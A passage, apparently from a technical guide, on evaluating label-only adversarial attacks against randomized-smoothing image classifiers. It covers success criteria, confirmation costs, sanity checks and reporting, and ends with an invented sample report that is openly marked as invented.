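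An attacker can also save queries by reusing what it learned about the noise in earlier rounds. PopSkipJump can start each search near the previous round's centre and slope, because these estimates change less and less from round to round. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on 20 images, gradually shortening the search ranges for both to one tenth of their original length by the tenth round.

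The total query count did not change significantly, because the search accounts for so few of the queries. At the 37 to 107 probes per search label calculated earlier, halving the search would reduce the total by only 0.5–1.3% (author's calculation). Reuse should help more in noisy versions of ADBA or ray search, which use more of their queries to compare or locate boundaries.

Before reusing the old slope on a smoothed classifier, the attacker should multiply it by the ratio of the new search interval's length to the old (author's inference). PopSkipJump measures the slope relative to the interval's length, but σ and n determine the band's absolute width. If the interval becomes a quarter shorter and the band stays the same, the relative slope also falls by a quarter. From the tenth round, the narrowed range for the slope extends only about 21% below the previous value, so it would miss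 the new one.

In the same 20-image test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also batched the search queries, sending five instead of one after each calculation of the most informative position. The search ran faster but used more queries, because the later queries in a batch could not take the earlier answers into account. The effect on the total number of queries was again small, and the two changes together saved more time than either one alone.

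An attacker can place all the queries in a batch at the most informative position or spread them over positions that each offer at least 90% as much expected information. Spreading them avoids exact repeats, but if the service shares noise within a batch, the attacker should send the queries separately.

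## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and what to report

One query shows whether an attack on a deterministic classifier worked, because the classifier always gives the same image the same label. A sampled smoothed classifier can label the same image differently each time, so one wrong label is much weaker evidence of success. Half of the labels it returns on the smoothed boundary are wrong, as are some on the correct side, so an attack that sends thousands of queries there will get many wrong labels even if it never succeeds.

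When the smoothed classifier bases each label on a single vote, it can mislabel even the unmodified image. An evaluator who stops at the first wrong label would then record a successful attack with a perturbation of length zero.

This mistake occurs in published evaluations of other randomized defences. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that reporting success from the first wrong answer can overstate an attack. They save the final images and classify them again with fresh noise. They reran an earlier attack, DiffAttack, on a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by a diffusion model. Averaging 50 fresh runs per image, they measured 61.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.9% in DiffAttack's original paper. The scoring may not explain the whole gap, since accuracy without an attack also differed between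 the two evaluations.

Accepting one wrong label can also make an attack look weaker. *AutoAttack*, a popular set of attacks, chooses a final image from the results of several methods. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack's code accepts a candidate after one wrong label, even from a randomized defence. A candidate mislabelled by chance can then replace a better one and get the right label on a retest. The paper proposes testing each candidate 20 times and keeping the one on which the classifier's accuracy is lowest. The evaluator should then score that candidate on new labels, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low (author's inference).

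### Three scores for the same attack

Maho and colleagues replace the single wrong label with a probability. They call a point x_a an *adversarial example of level P* for the original image x_o if

P( g_σ,n(x_a) ≠ g_σ(x_o) ) ≥ P

An attack can be counted as successful if the sampled classifier, given the finished image, returns a label other than the original image's ideal label with probability at least P. At P = 0.5, the nearest image that meets this criterion lies on the smoothed boundary, and a higher P puts it farther from the original. This criterion suits an attacker who has only one chance to use the finished image.

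Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the *border distance*. The evaluator draws a line from the original image through the attack's final point and measures the distance from the original image to where the line crosses the ideal boundary. This distance doesn't depend on where along the line the attack stopped. Finding the crossing requires privileged access to the true class probabilities. Nobody can compute these exactly for a smoothed classifier, but with 10,000 votes near the crossing, the evaluator can locate it with a standard error of about 0.003 at σ = 0.25 (author's calculation, for a flat boundary crossed at a right angle).

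Border distance can be compared across classifiers with different amounts of noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that a score should not change when a vote over infinitely many random answers replaces a single one, because the boundary does not move. Accuracy under attack fails this test, and it differs between noise levels even when the perturbation has length zero. The researchers also divide border distances by √d, so a value of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 0.55. A reader has to multiply by √d before comparing the distance with a certified radius.

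The third score, success at least once in N attempts, suits an attacker who can resend the same image and loses nothing by failing. Lucas and colleagues studied this case.

The table gives all three scores for four possible final points. The values are the author's calculations for an image 0.32 from a flat boundary, with σ = 0.25, n = 100 and independent noise.

| Final point | Length of perturbation | Wrong labels | Level 0.9? | Border distance | At least one wrong label in 10 |
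|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the normal, 0.05 short of the boundary | 0.27 | 6% | No | 0.32 | 43% |
| Along the normal, on the boundary | 0.32 | 50% | No | 0.32 | 99.9% |
| Along the normal, 0.05 past the boundary | 0.37 | 94% | Yes | 0.32 | above 99.9% |
| At 60 degrees to the normal, 0.08 past the boundary | 0.80 | 99.5% | Yes | 0.64 | above 99.9% |

The attack that stopped just short of the boundary found the best possible direction, so its border distance is excellent, but it fails at level 0.9. The attack at 60 degrees passes easily, but its perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary. An evaluator who reports only one of these scores can make either attack look better.

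The definition of level P, read literally, also counts an abstention as a success. With the PREDICT settings used earlier, a point then reaches level 0.9 about 0.065 before the boundary. If only a wrong class counts as a success, the point must be about 0.15 past the boundary to reach the same level (author's calculations).

### What it costs to confirm a level

A plain majority of 100 votes returns a wrong label 90% of the time when each vote has about a 56% chance of being wrong. For σ = 0.25 and a flat boundary, the point must lie σΦ⁻¹(0.563) ≈ 0.04 past the boundary to reach that rate. With a single vote (n = 1), it would have to lie 0.32 past the boundary.

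Labels alone can confirm the level, without the votes. If the true probability of a wrong label were below 0.9, a run of 29 wrong labels would occur less than 5% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. This is the bound α^(1/n) that Cohen and colleagues use for unanimous votes, applied to labels. The table gives the distance and the run of wrong labels needed for several levels (author's calculations).

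| Level P | Distance past a flat boundary, σ = 0.25 and n = 100 | Wrong labels in a row for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.026 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.073 | 299 |

Maho and colleagues write that checking a point takes on the order of 1/P queries, but the number actually grows like 1/(1 − P), as the last column shows. Their experiments use fewer queries by accepting a point if a share P of its votes is wrong. This test is much stricter than their definition. For P = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the point must lie about 0.32 past a flat boundary instead of 0.04. The difference probably had little effect on their main result, since their perturbations were far longer than these distances.

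A point exactly 0.04 past the boundary meets the definition but passes the 29-label test only about 5% of the time. A point must lie about 0.084 past the boundary to pass 90% of the time. A test that allows one original label in 46, or two in 61, supports the same claim if the evaluator chooses the rule in advance. Starting with 29 labels and extending to 46 after seeing one original label raises the risk of a false confirmation from about 5% to 7%.

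Testing several candidates creates a similar problem. If ten candidates each have a wrong-label probability just under 0.9, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. Requiring 51 wrong labels in a row from each candidate lowers that chance to below 5% (author's calculations).

These labels should count toward the attacker's query budget if the attacker needs the assurance. They hardly matter to an attack that sends 100,000 queries, but 29 labels would use up more than half of the 50-query budget in the tests of DPAttack. An evaluator who can see the votes needs fewer of them and uses none of the attacker's queries. At a point 0.084 past the boundary, about 440 votes are enough to show that the wrong share exceeds 56%, compared with the 2,900 votes behind 29 labels (author's calculation, for a 90% chance of passing).

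### Checks that expose a bad evaluation

A few wrong labels are normal inside the certified radius, but each label is still more likely than not to be the original class. The chance of 29 wrong labels in a row is therefore below one in 500 million. If an attack produces such a run, the evaluator has probably measured σ and the perturbation on different pixel scales, or the service is reusing noise. The certificate may also be wrong, though at Cohen and colleagues' usual setting this happens for at most about one image in 1,000.

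Comparing attack results with certified accuracy is valid only if the attack and the certificate use the same measure of distance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes this comparison for a classifier that takes 20 votes at σ = 0.25. The attack limits the change to each feature, whereas the certificate limits the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so the paper calls the comparison a consistency check and not a proof. With 16 features, for example, a limit of 0.15 per feature allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.6. Both measures must also cover the same set of inputs. The paper's attack success rate covers only inputs the classifier gets right without an attack, while certified accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues define it, is a share of the whole test set.

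**Failure under fresh noise.** An evaluator should save the final images and send them again after the attack, with new noise. When Du and colleagues increased the number of fresh runs per image from 1 to 50, accuracy under DiffAttack rose from 55.5% to 61.6%, but accuracy under their own attack fell from 45.7% to 42.8%. Averaging favours the more likely label, so DiffAttack probably left more of its images on the correct side of the boundary (author's interpretation).

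*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends the opposite test. The evaluator removes the randomness by fixing one random choice, then confirms that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back, and the success rate should begin to fall.

The evaluator should log the share of misclassified probes in every round. If the probes start no more than √(β² + w²) from a flat boundary, this share lies between 16% and 84%. A share outside that range means that the line search ended too far from the boundary. If all the probes return the same label, they give no estimate of the boundary's normal, and HopSkipJump can crash. Crashed runs should count as failures, because leaving them out of the median would remove some of the images on which the attack did worst.

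Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. If the distance curve is still falling when the attack ends, the budget was too small. With noisy labels, however, a flat curve can also mean that the attack is stuck. This happened to HopSkipJump in the tests where more queries barely helped but repeating each query did. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning the attack on a few images with a much larger n. If the distance drops, noise was limiting the attack.

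A curve that records the shortest perturbation ever to receive a wrong label also keeps falling as chance wrong labels accumulate. Plotting border distances, or only points confirmed with fresh labels, avoids this.

**The attack may not have been adapted to noise.** In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that evaluations with unadapted attacks are of very limited use, and that randomized models were the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed. PopSkipJump is a later label-only attack that is adapted to noise. A reader can check whether an attack's line search allows for wrong answers, whether its probe radius suits the width of the band, and whether its number of probes grows with the noise. An evaluator with access to the model can also run a gradient attack on the same images. The gradient attack should find shorter perturbations on almost all of them, and a large gap in length suggests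 that a better label-only attack may exist.

### What to report

The number of votes, n, needs the most care, because a service may use votes for more than the label. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) run their ImageNet classifier 2,000 times per image at σ = 0.5, with 50 votes for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. Only the 50 affect the noisy band, whose half-width is 0.089. A reader who took n to be 2,000 would calculate 0.014 (author's calculation). Their more efficient method replaces the 1,950 certificate votes with a single run, which reduces the total from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of about 39. The label is as noisy as before because it still depends on 50 votes.

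The report should also state how the noise is seeded, as Zargarbashi and colleagues do. In their setup, the classifier draws new noise for every query, and the attacker chooses a perturbation without knowing that noise.

The report should include the whole curve of distance against queries, because the final distance alone doesn't show how much each further query gained. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plot the median border distance with a band from the 40th to the 60th percentile, which covers only the middle fifth of the images. The 10th and 90th percentiles would show much more of the difference between easy and hard images. PopSkipJump uses a different number of queries on each image, so comparing all images at the same query counts is clearer than comparing them after the same number of rounds.

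Clean accuracy should be measured with the same n and abstention rule as the attack. In tests by Du and colleagues, increasing the runs per image from 1 to 50 raised one defence's clean accuracy from 72% to 86%. For systems that abstain, Carlini and colleagues recommend showing how clean accuracy changes with the threshold.

The following table is a completed report for an invented evaluation. None of its numbers come from an experiment.

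| Item to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Data and noise | CIFAR-10; σ = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Votes per label, n | 100; half-width of the band 0.031 calculated, 0.033 measured |
| Abstention rule | None; plain majority |
| Seed policy | Fresh noise for every query; variance ratio of 1.1 in the test with blocks of repeats |
| Clean accuracy | 77% at n = 100 (154 of 200 images, all of them attacked) |
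| Attack | Untargeted; noisy binary search; probe radius 0.55 times the current distance |
| Label queries per image | 160,029: 60 for the starting point, 4,300 for line searches, 155,640 for probes and 29 for confirmation |
| Votes per image | About 16 million for the attack; 40,000 more for the evaluator to measure four border distances |
| Median border distance (10th–90th percentile) | 2.10 (1.20–3.60) after 5,000 queries; 1.30 (0.71–2.40) after 20,000; 0.86 (0.45–1.60) after 80,000; 0.81 (0.42–1.50) after 160,000 |
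| Success at level 0.9, with 95% confidence per image | 131 of 154 images, at points about 0.08 past the boundary |
| Checks | No confirmed point inside a certified radius; no round with identical probe labels; on 20 images, a median distance of 0.78 with n = 10,000 and 0.80 with n = 100 |

The last doubling of the budget shortened the median distance by only 6%, and the rerun with more votes suggests that noise did not prevent a larger drop. The 23 unconfirmed images are weak evidence of robustness, because about 13% of points placed 0.08 past a flat boundary fail the 29-label test by chance, which would account for 20 of the 23. Placing the points 0.10 past the boundary would reduce such failures to about 2% and lengthen each perturbation by only about 0.02 (author's calculations).
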